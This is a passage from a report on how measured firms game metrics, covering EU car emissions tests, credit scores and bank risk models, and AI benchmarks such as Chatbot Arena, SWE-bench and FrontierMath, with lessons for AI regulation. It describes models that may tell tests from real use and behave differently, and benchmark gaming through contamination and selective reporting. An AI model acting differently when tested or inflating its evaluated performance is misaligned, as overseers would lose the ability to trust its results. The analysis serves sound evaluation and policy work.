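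The Commission said that delaying the update would give manufacturers time to invest in better vehicles and encourage longer electric ranges, according to a statement quoted in Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026) notes that member states and the European Parliament can still object. A longer range makes more electric driving possible only if owners charge their cars, and Tuoi Tre News gives their failure to do so as a chief reason for the gap.

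Carmakers in this case resisted a correction to the metric. The ratchet effect does not explain this, because they were not holding down their results to avoid a harder target, and official emissions kept falling. The case is closer to the illustration in which a regulator measures the inflation in firms' scores and adjusts for it, except that carmakers could also lobby against the adjustment. They argued that they needed more time even though they were reporting excellent scores.

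The Commission intends to update the utility factor regularly from 2030, using real driving data. This could create the opposite of a ratchet. If owners charged their cars more often, the assumed electric share would rise and official emissions would fall, so carmakers would have a reason to encourage charging. The incentive would be weak if the Commission used one average for the whole industry, because a company that persuaded its customers to charge more would share the benefit with all its rivals.

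### How much of the progress was real

Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of new cars in the EU fell by 28 per cent. Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15 per cent. By that estimate, a little over half of the official reduction was real, up from one-third under the old test.

Almost all of the real progress came from battery electric cars. Without them, the official average fell by 16 per cent, but real emissions fell by only 1 per cent. The targets did very little in those years to make cars with engines cleaner on the road, but they gave carmakers a strong reason to sell cars with no exhaust. Preparing an electric car for the test cannot lower its result, which is already zero, and its driver cannot run it on petrol. Subsidies and falling battery prices also contributed to the rise in electric sales.

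A strict target can therefore produce real improvement even when the test is easy to game, if it pushes firms towards a product with almost no gap between tested and real-world emissions. The earlier theory suggests that firms will prefer this once gaming becomes expensive or is no longer possible. Plug-in hybrids delayed that point because they greatly reduced official emissions figures and cost carmakers less than a fully electric line-up. The proposed postponement would keep that option open for another three years.

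Díaz and colleagues recommend a further correction that would lower a manufacturer's future targets in proportion to any growth in the gap between its cars' laboratory and on-road emissions. EU law already requires the Commission to assess such a mechanism, which could start in 2030, and Díaz and colleagues argue that the on-board data would allow it to start in 2027. If it worked, cutting emissions only in the laboratory would no longer help a carmaker. But the mechanism would penalise only growth in the gap, so a company whose cars already emit much more on the road than in the laboratory would keep that advantage.

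### Lessons for AI regulation

If an AI model can tell a test from ordinary use, its regulator faces the same problem as the officials who tested Volkswagen's cars. Laboratory experiments have examined this possibility directly. A regulator with this problem needs evidence from real use, or from a setting the model cannot distinguish from it, because repeating the same test more carefully does not help. The truck engines suggest a less obvious danger, that a model may behave differently simply because customers use it in ways the test does not include, such as long conversations.

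The slow pace of revision is a greater concern for AI than for cars. The gap under the old test grew for about 15 years before the EU replaced that test. Cars began recording their fuel use in 2021, the first data came out in 2024, and regular updates based on the data are due to begin in 2030. A carmaker needs years to design an engine, but an AI developer that releases a model every four months would release 27 in those nine years.

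Changing tests can give developers a reason to do badly at first. For example, an AI regulator might introduce a new safety test and require developers to halve their failure rate within three years, measured against their first results. A worse first result would make the target easier to meet. Setting the target failure rate in advance would avoid this, but the regulator would have to choose it before knowing what scores to expect.

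The most important difference from AI is that emissions have physical units. Litres of fuel convert into grams of CO2 by a fixed formula, so the result does not depend on who calculates it. An AI developer could record how often its model refuses requests, but someone would still have to judge which requests were dangerous and whether the answers did harm. A user who gets help with a crime will not report it. Outside researchers can test a released model cheaply, as the West Virginia team tested cars on the road, but they have to invent the requests and cannot see what real users ask.

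European regulators and carmakers largely accept the same field measurement of emissions, but they have spent years arguing over when to use it. An AI regulator would also have to argue over the measurement itself.

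## Field record: credit scoring and bank risk models

Whether a borrower repaid is hard to dispute, although lenders may wait years to find out. A credit score forecasts that outcome. The best-known American score, from the company FICO, runs from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower chance of default. FICO calculates it from three credit bureaus' records of people's debts and payments.

Borrowers respond to credit scores by changing what is in their files, and lenders respond by changing how carefully they check applicants. Banks can also change the risk models that set their own capital requirements. This last case most resembles an AI developer that runs its own compliance tests, because the firm produces the measurement its regulator uses to judge it.

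### Borrowers who change their files

Suppose a borrower owes $4,000 on a credit card with a limit of $5,000. That is 80 per cent of the available credit, which scoring formulas treat as a sign of risk. The borrower could get the figure down to 20 per cent in several ways:

- Repay $3,000 out of income, leaving a debt of $1,000.
- Borrow $3,000 from a friend, pay it onto the card just before applying for a loan, and run the balance up again afterwards.
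- Pay a stranger to be added to a card with a limit of $20,000 and a balance of $1,000. The file then shows debts of $5,000 against limits of $25,000.

Repaying the debt is improvement, because the borrower owes less and can cope better with a setback. The other two methods are gaming, the only response the lender faced in Perdomo and colleagues' simulation.

A cardholder can name an "authorized user", who may spend on the account but does not have to repay the debt. Paying to become an authorized user on a stranger's account is known as "piggybacking", and it exists because of a US rule against discrimination. *Credit Where None Is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) explains that the rule requires lenders to consider accounts on which a person is a spouse's authorized user. Card companies generally report all authorized users without saying which ones are spouses, so scoring companies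 can't tell a spouse from a paying stranger and have to treat them alike.

Avery and colleagues simulated the effect on scores, using a Federal Reserve scale from 0 to 100. People at the bottom gained about 7 points, and people who started at 4 gained about 10. The simulation measured how much people could gain under the formula, but not how many bought the service.

Families also do this for free, by adding young relatives to their accounts as authorized users. A newer study described in Money found that becoming an authorized user raised young people's scores by 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the account. About 16 per cent of 21-year-olds were authorized users, nearly double the share in 2010. The researchers concluded that this inflates scores relative to people's real credit quality. Most of these families probably don't think of it as gaming the score, but lenders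 misjudge the borrower's credit quality in the same way whatever the family intended.

In 2007 FICO announced that its next formula would ignore authorized users. This would have ended piggybacking, but also hurt the spouses whom the law protects. FICO reversed the decision in 2008, saying the new formula would still count genuine authorized users but limit the benefit of paid ones. According to SavvyMoney's *What is Credit Piggybacking?*, some card companies also stopped reporting authorized users to the bureaus. But the practice still had a market in 2022, when the US Federal Trade Commission accused a company of cheating customers with promises to repair their credit by piggybacking.

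A newer formula, FICO 10T, makes the friend's loan less useful. ABA Banking Journal's *FHFA nearing deal to use new FICO credit scoring model for mortgages* (2025) reports that it considers a borrower's debts over the previous 24 months. A borrower who used 80 per cent of their credit for 23 months and 20 per cent in the last month would have an average of 77.5 per cent. The real formula is more complicated than an average, but the principle is the same. To get the full benefit, the borrower has to keep the balance low for two years, which is hard to do without actually owing less. The longer record may not help against piggybacking, because a long-standing account can add its own history to the borrower's record.

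### Lenders and the 620 threshold

Many American lenders sell their mortgages soon after making them. The buyers bundle the loans into securities, a process called securitization, and investors then bear most of the losses if borrowers default. Two of the largest buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the US government oversees. In the 1990s they released research linking about half of all defaults to borrowers with credit scores below 620, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. The industry adopted 620 as a rule of thumb. The number of mortgages jumps at that score, although a borrower at 619 is almost identical to one at 621.

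Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used this jump to study how lenders behave when they expect to sell a loan. Investors were more willing to buy loans above 620, so a loan at 621 was easier to sell than one at 619. If lenders checked both borrowers equally well, loans just above the line should default about as often as those just below, or slightly less often. In a sample of subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers), those just above the line defaulted about 10 to 25 per cent more often. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders took less care over loans they expected to sell.

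Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute the explanation. They argue that lenders may have used 620 as their own cutoff for checking applicants more closely. A thorough check costs about the same for everybody but catches more bad loans among risky applicants, so a lender might reserve it for people below a cutoff. Defaults would then jump at 620 even if lenders kept every loan. In their earlier study of mostly ordinary mortgages, the default rate did jump at 620, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not.

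Keys and colleagues replied that this comparison wrongly combined loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the 620 rule applied only to loans with little documentation. A later paper, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), again found an effect on subprime loans with little documentation, which depended on how many loans lenders sold and how long they had to wait to sell them. The case that securitization made lenders careless is therefore strongest for these loans, while Bubb and Kaufman's explanation fits ordinary mortgages better.

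Under either explanation, lenders looked less closely at borrowers whose credit scores had cleared 620. This did not require any borrower to change their score. A pass mark for AI could similarly lead companies that buy approved models to skip their own testing. Safety in use could then fall even if no developer gamed the test.

### A default model that stopped working

When lenders screen borrowers less carefully, the models that others use to predict defaults also become less accurate. Suppose 100 people with a credit score of 640 apply for a loan. Eighty have secure jobs, and 5 per cent of them would default. The other 20 have insecure jobs, and 30 per cent of them would default. A lender that phones employers and turns down the insecure group has a default rate of 5 per cent. If the lender stops phoning and approves everyone, four people from the first group and six from the second default,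 so the rate doubles to 10 per cent. A model fitted to the earlier loans would still predict 5 per cent for a score of 640, because its data did not include job security.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, found this pattern in subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. As securitization grew, lenders had more reason to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even if other information suggested the borrower was riskier. Lenders came to set interest rates using only the reported characteristics. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from years with little securitization and applied it to later loans. It predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers with low scores or little documentation, for whom a lender's personal knowledge had mattered most.

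Lenders' behaviour may not explain the whole failure, because default models have also broken down in periods with almost no private securitization. The size of the error among borrowers who needed a personal check is better evidence for the argument than the size of the overall error.

Refitting the model every year would have helped only slowly, because many loans take years to go bad and each new version would have reflected how lenders behaved some time earlier. An AI regulator would face the same lag if it adjusted its test using reports of harm from models that developers had already replaced.

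### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. From 1988, international rules known as Basel I set the amount by sorting loans into a few broad categories. Within a category, a risky loan earned more interest than a safe one but needed no more capital, so banks had a reason to prefer risky loans. Basel II was meant to correct this. From 2007, it let banks use their own models to estimate each corporate borrower's chance of default within a year, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

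Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, only 45 adopted the new approach, but these accounted for about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years each of these banks' estimates set the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others. The banks reported estimates for both.

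Because many companies borrowed from more than one of these banks, Behn and colleagues could compare two estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year, only one of which affected capital requirements. The estimates that affected requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower, which cut the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. Across all the loans under the new approach, using actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent, from about €46 billion to €80 billion.

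Bad luck or poor forecasting cannot easily explain these results. Banks charged similar or higher interest rates to the companies with the lower default estimates, which suggests that they knew about the risk. The estimates were also furthest below actual default rates where a low estimate saved the most capital, and they tended to be lower at banks short of capital.

Behn and colleagues found no significant change in banks' default estimates when a loan moved to the new approach. But estimates fell further short of actual default rates for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and say their study is not about outright fraud. A bank could produce this result by lending more to companies whose weaknesses the model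 missed, or by leaving bad news that was hard to verify out of its assessments.

An AI developer's internal safety test might similarly be accurate while engineers use it only to find faults, then become less accurate once a regulator accepts it as proof of compliance. Approving the test on its past record would not prevent this. German supervisors approved a model only after a bank had used it for at least three years, and then required the bank to validate it every year. The estimates were still too low in every year up to 2012, when the data end.

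The shortfall was larger where banks had more freedom over their models. It seemed smaller for companies that also had a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could use the rating to check the bank's figure. Only 0.1 per cent of the companies had an outside rating, so the evidence for this is weak, but it fits the Gujarat experiment, in which a change to auditors' incentives made their reports more accurate.

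In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found a similar pattern in large US loans that several banks had made together. Banks with less capital tended to report a lower risk than their partners did for the same borrower. Regulators could use this comparison without waiting for defaults if they had several firms measure the same thing. But it reveals only differences between firms, so it would miss an error they all shared.

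### Floors on the models' results

Regulators still let banks use their own models but limited how far the models could lower capital requirements. Under the final version of Basel III, agreed in 2017, a bank that uses its own models must hold at least 72.5 per cent of the capital that the standard formula would require. The EU began phasing in this *output floor* in 2025, and the full level is due in 2030.

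Suppose the standard formula would require €100 million of capital from each of three banks:

| Requirement from an honest model | Requirement the bank reports | Requirement after the floor |
|---|---|---|
| €90 million | €75 million | €75 million |
| €80 million | €60 million | €72.5 million |
| €50 million | €50 million | €72.5 million |

The first bank keeps all €15 million it gained by understating its risk, because its result is still above the floor. The second keeps €7.5 million of its €20 million. The third reported honestly but has to hold €22.5 million more than its real risk justifies. It could now switch to riskier loans until its model's requirement reached €72.5 million without needing more capital, the same kind of switch that Basel I encouraged.

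The floor therefore caps the gain from gaming but also weakens the reward for being safe. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer reduce its obligations through good results on its own tests, but only up to a limit set by a cruder outside test. The limit would work best against the most extreme claims and do little about modest exaggeration.

Behn and colleagues support limits on banks' discretion. But in an earlier policy brief, written when Basel III was still a draft, they doubted that more complexity would make the system more stable and favoured simpler rules. Basel I was simple, yet banks found a way to profit from it too. The choice is partly between a crude measure that ignores differences in risk and a finer one that the regulated firms can influence.

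### New mortgage scores in the United States

The rules on American mortgage scores have changed several times since late 2025. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) announced that its automated system would drop the 620 minimum score for new loan applications from 16 November 2025. The system now uses its own assessment of many credit factors. Bill Pulte, who heads the agency that regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, called this a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", as Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* reports. The change should give lenders less reason to treat borrowers at 619 and 621 differently. But credit scores still affect the upfront fees on a loan, so borrowers still benefit from a higher score.

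Pulte's agency also ended FICO's monopoly. VantageScore, a rival that the three credit bureaus created, entered a 50-lender trial in May 2026 and became available to all lenders that sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on 4 September. At first, lenders had to deduct 20 points from a VantageScore before calculating fees, to allow for differences between the two formulas. Bolivar (2026) reports in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* that the deduction ended for loans settled from 1 October.

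Lenders can now choose the higher of a borrower's FICO score and VantageScore. United Wholesale Mortgage, one of the largest lenders, obtains both and uses the higher one, according to The Korea Daily's *Mortgage Credit Scoring* (2026). An executive at the lender described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708.

Choosing the higher of two honest credit scores inflates the result on average. Suppose a borrower's true score is 680, and each of two formulas is independently equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 too low. Both are too low a quarter of the time, so the higher score is 660. Otherwise it is 700, which makes the average 690, or 10 points too high. If one formula also scores 20 points higher on average than the other and nobody subtracts the difference, the average higher score becomes 705. An AI developer that reports the best of several test runs gets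 an inflated score in the same way, even if every run is honest.

VantageScore's share of newly securitized mortgages rose from 5 per cent in September to more than 20 per cent in October, according to company figures reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). The end of the deduction probably explains only part of the increase, because the score had also just become available to every lender.

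A higher score can be accurate. VantageScore says its formula uses far more data than older ones and can help lenders assess people with short credit histories. If the company is right, some borrowers are getting a fairer score. But investors worry that risky loans will get terms meant for safer ones. An analysis by the consulting firm Milliman, cited by The Korea Daily, found that during the trial, loans with a VantageScore carried interest rates up to 0.2 percentage points higher than FICO loans in similar score ranges. The market may already have been pricing these loans as riskier, although the lenders in the trial may also have differed from the rest.

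Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could respond by raising fees. Rossi (2026), in *Credit Allocation Shifts as a Result of Lender Choice*, analysed 200,000 loans and expects higher fees to push many borrowers with scores of 660 to 740 towards government-insured loans, and many above 760 towards private investors. If the safest borrowers left, the remaining loans would be riskier on average, and the two companies might have to raise fees again.

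Private investors have been more cautious. Nunes (2026), in *As new credit score models hit RMBS, investors want performance data*, reports that the rating agency Fitch would rate a mortgage pool if loans with alternative scores made up no more than 10 per cent of it. Like the output floor, this cap limits the damage an unproven measure can do.

Regulators are also considering whether to let lenders use two credit reports instead of three. Bank of America's analysts found that this would raise scores under both formulas (Finkelstein, 2026, *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*). FICO 10T, the formula with the 24-month record, is due for full adoption in September 2028. Borrowers would then have more reason to reduce their debts early, but lenders could still choose between two scores.

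### How many rounds the record contains

Most of these studies measure how firms responded to one rule or one reform. The studies of the 620 threshold compare loans on either side of a fixed cutoff. Rajan and colleagues follow lenders for a decade, but the lenders were adapting to a growing market for their loans, not to repeated revisions of a rule. Behn and colleagues measure the effects of one reform. These studies are good evidence that firms neglect what a metric leaves out and that a firm's own estimates drift in its favour, but they cannot show whether repeated revision would have corrected either problem.

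Piggybacking and the Basel rules come closer to repeated adaptation. FICO and the sellers of card accounts responded to each other, but nobody has published comparable measures of score inflation before and after FICO changed its formula. The Basel rules went from broad categories to banks' own models and then to floors, and banks exploited each of the first two versions. In 1977 the economist Edward Kane, quoted by Behn and colleagues, described regulators and markets that "chase each other round and round". But the Basel revisions took almost 30 years to agree, and it is too early to know how banks will adapt to the full floor.

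The mortgage reforms have moved much faster, with at least three rule changes in the 11 months to October 2026. But a round also requires results, and the loans made under the new rules are too recent to show much about defaults. The regulator has therefore revised its rules in response to prices, competition and complaints, before it could know whether the new scores predict risk any better. An AI regulator that updated its test every few months could easily do the same.

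## Observed AI releases: models built for the benchmark

AI developers already go through rounds this quickly with public benchmarks. No regulator enforces these tests, but a high score brings attention and sales. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how AI labs promote new models with their scores on coding benchmarks, and how other companies use those scores to choose which tools to buy.

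A round starts when somebody publishes a benchmark. It often ends in saturation, when top scores are so high that the test no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found that nearly half were saturated and that older benchmarks were more likely to be.

Developers can adapt to a benchmark in four main ways. They can train a model on the test questions, on purpose or by accident, or train it on similar tasks. They can also try several versions in private and publish only the best score, or submit a different version from the one customers get. Training on similar tasks is the hardest to judge because it may also make the model better at real work.

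### Private variants at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a request, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By 2025 it was so influential that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores, according to Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. The site calculates scores from the votes with a formula in which each model has a strength, π. Model A's chance of beating model B is:

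π_A / (π_A + π_B)

On the published scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their contests, and a model rated 10 points above should win about 51 per cent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions at once and published only their preferred version's score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

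If a company tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high on average, even if the versions are identical. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200 and measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of ten identical copies would score about 1,217 on average, and the best of 27 would score about 1,222.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the normal margin of error. That is correct, but a company that can hide its lower score still benefits from the difference.

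The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the site, objected that they had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, with the gain shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. New votes do reduce errors due to luck, so if a version scores 22 points too high after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 votes with average luck would cut the error to about 11.

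But more votes do not remove real differences in how much Arena users like each version. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model. Both were serious candidates for release, and each was slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059 on Arena. Some of that gap may be luck, but a company choosing between them would have had a strong reason to release the higher-scoring one.

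LMArena considers this useful because it helps developers find their best models. Whether it counts as improvement or gaming depends on whether other users want the same things as Arena voters, which Arena votes alone cannot show.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit private versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of the paper's authors worked, and that this was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and LMArena depends on its reputation.

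Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena instead planned that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would be marked "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. A regulator could go further by counting every official submission, but it could not easily count the tests a developer runs on its own computers.

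### Practising for the test

Companies that test many models on the Arena also see more of what its users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January 2025, so old requests help predict new ones.

To estimate how much this data helps, they trained three copies of a small language model with different amounts of it. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers to 500 difficult Arena requests with those of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

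| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena requests | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to the Arena. LMArena replied that the experiment used a fixed set of requests and an AI judge, so it did not measure how human voters on the live site would respond. The MMLU score is also only weak evidence that the training was useless elsewhere, because MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a model could become much more helpful in conversation without learning new facts.

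Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) described this problem before the dispute, in *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence*. Suppose model A scores 70 on a set of exam questions and model B scores 60, but only A was trained on questions of that type. If both models are then given the same training on such questions and both score 72, A's lead came from its earlier training. A buyer who saw only the first scores would conclude that A was the more capable model.

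Developers now create practice tasks on a large scale, and some check that they have not copied the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks to find shared passages, near-duplicates and questions with the same meaning. The benchmarks included three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. This kind of check cannot measure how much practice on terminal tasks improves a model's other work.

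### The Llama 4 submission

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, gave an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version", enough for second place. The version the public could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

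In the more than 2,000 contests that LMArena published, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth, so these features explain only part of its success. Neighbouring models often have similar scores, so a fall of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality.

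Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters, and then changed its rules. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven results elsewhere on early technical problems. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

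This resembles the light, specially prepared cars that manufacturers submitted for emissions tests, except that here anyone could find the gap between performance in the test and performance in use within days. LMArena only had to run the same test on the public version. A regulator could do the same if it had the right to take a copy of the model that customers use.

Test settings can affect a score as much as using a special version of the model. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter for OpenAI's own system, according to EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI highlighted the higher figure in its announcement. That figure may be a fair guide to the performance customers will get if they can use the same adapter. Comparing it with a rival's score from the standard setup would still be misleading.

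Marking rules also affect scores. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis began to accept answers worded as "The best answer is A", the smaller Llama 4 model's overall score rose from 36 to 43 without any change to the model.

### A coding benchmark from release to replacement

SWE-bench has gone through several rounds since researchers released it in 2023. In each task, an AI model gets a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects and must repair the code. The model passes if its repair satisfies automatic checks it cannot see.

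Some of the original tasks were unfair because the checks required details that the bug report did not mention. OpenAI therefore asked software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and in August 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted this score whenever they launched a leading model.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company would stop reporting the score. OpenAI had re-examined 138 tasks that one of its older models often failed, and engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 tasks. These made up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, so an honest model that failed all of them could score at most about 84 per cent.

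The second reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training. The bug reports and their fixes are public, and developers train models on large amounts of public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the bug report for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

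Contamination helps most on unfair tasks, because memorizing the original fix also gives a model the details that the task description left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score on the 500-task test. For one of these tasks, the checks required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting and roughly when the project had introduced it.

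OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorized, so its analysis cannot show how much contamination raised the scores overall. OpenAI also competes on this benchmark, although it found that its own model was contaminated too.

Searching training data for exact copies of test questions is not enough to prevent contamination. *BAITBENCH* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that a paraphrased question can get past such a search. Test material can also reach a model through data sets derived from the benchmark.

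OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

If 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have checks so loose that an incomplete repair can pass. OpenAI's reviewers put such tasks at 4 to 9 per cent of the benchmark, depending on the method, so they could account for much of the score above 70 per cent, but perhaps not all of it. The rest could come from familiarity with the original code or from lucky guesses. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, although less than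 in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory.

This history only partly matches the cycle that the theory of repeated revision predicts. As in the theory, developers adapted to each new test, and its makers then had to revise it. The process shows no sign of settling down. But the makers used each test until it had nearly stopped distinguishing between models and then looked for another, instead of measuring the inflation in scores and correcting for it, as the regulator in the pass-mark illustration does.

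The basic theory also assumes that an honest participant who is good enough can pass. In both of these benchmarks, many tasks penalised correct work, and these flaws mattered more as models improved. Most failures probably reflect the model's limits when it scores 40 per cent, but most may reflect flaws in the test when it scores 80 per cent.

New questions did not send developers back to their 2023 starting point. Scores rose 57 points in eight months, which suggests that either real coding skill or methods of preparing for such tests carried over from the earlier benchmark. The two can't be distinguished from the scores alone, although in theory new tests help much more if skill carries over rather than test preparation.

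### Real progress on FrontierMath

FrontierMath offers better evidence that rapidly rising scores can reflect real gains in ability. The research group Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians to write original problems and kept nearly all of them private. When Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent. In July 2025 it added a harder set, Tier 4, on which the best score was about 5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

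The two scores come from different versions of the test. OpenAI had found more errors than expected, so Epoch AI had two AI models search for suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to check the ones they flagged. The June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all 19 had wrong official answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 per cent on the first version. The revision therefore explains part of the rise, but scores were already rising on the old version and kept rising on the new one, from 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 90.2 for Claude Fable 5 and then 97.6.

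Another reason for doubt is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, before the revision, had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI withheld the other 20, so models' scores on the two sets can be compared. The results for three OpenAI models come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

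| Model | Solved of the 28 that OpenAI had | Solved of the 20 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

OpenAI's models did worse every time on the problems the company held than on the ones withheld from it. Training on the held problems should have had the opposite effect, but the withheld problems may be easier. Testing a model from a rival without access to either group would help to settle this, because it should show the same gap if difficulty is the cause.

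On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the rest. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, but Epoch AI did not find either of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

The latest score makes this explanation less plausible. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems that remained after the revision. If the test covered all 41, the model missed at most one of the withheld problems.

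Models only have to submit a final answer, so they can sometimes solve a problem by numerical experiment without doing the mathematics behind it. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, told QbitAI's readers that earlier AI systems had looked for such shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

Unsolved problems are a stronger test because models have no answers to memorise. At the launch, OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems, and AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes Epoch AI's next benchmark, a set of 68 significant problems that were still open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in a form that a computer can check. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved two,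 which it could not have done just by preparing for a known test.

Results on other tests of the same skill also help separate progress from gaming. Lee combines many benchmarks into common scales in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, so its lead does not rest on FrontierMath alone. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A regulator could make a similar comparison to look for developers whose models do far better on the official test than on other tests of the same kind of safety.

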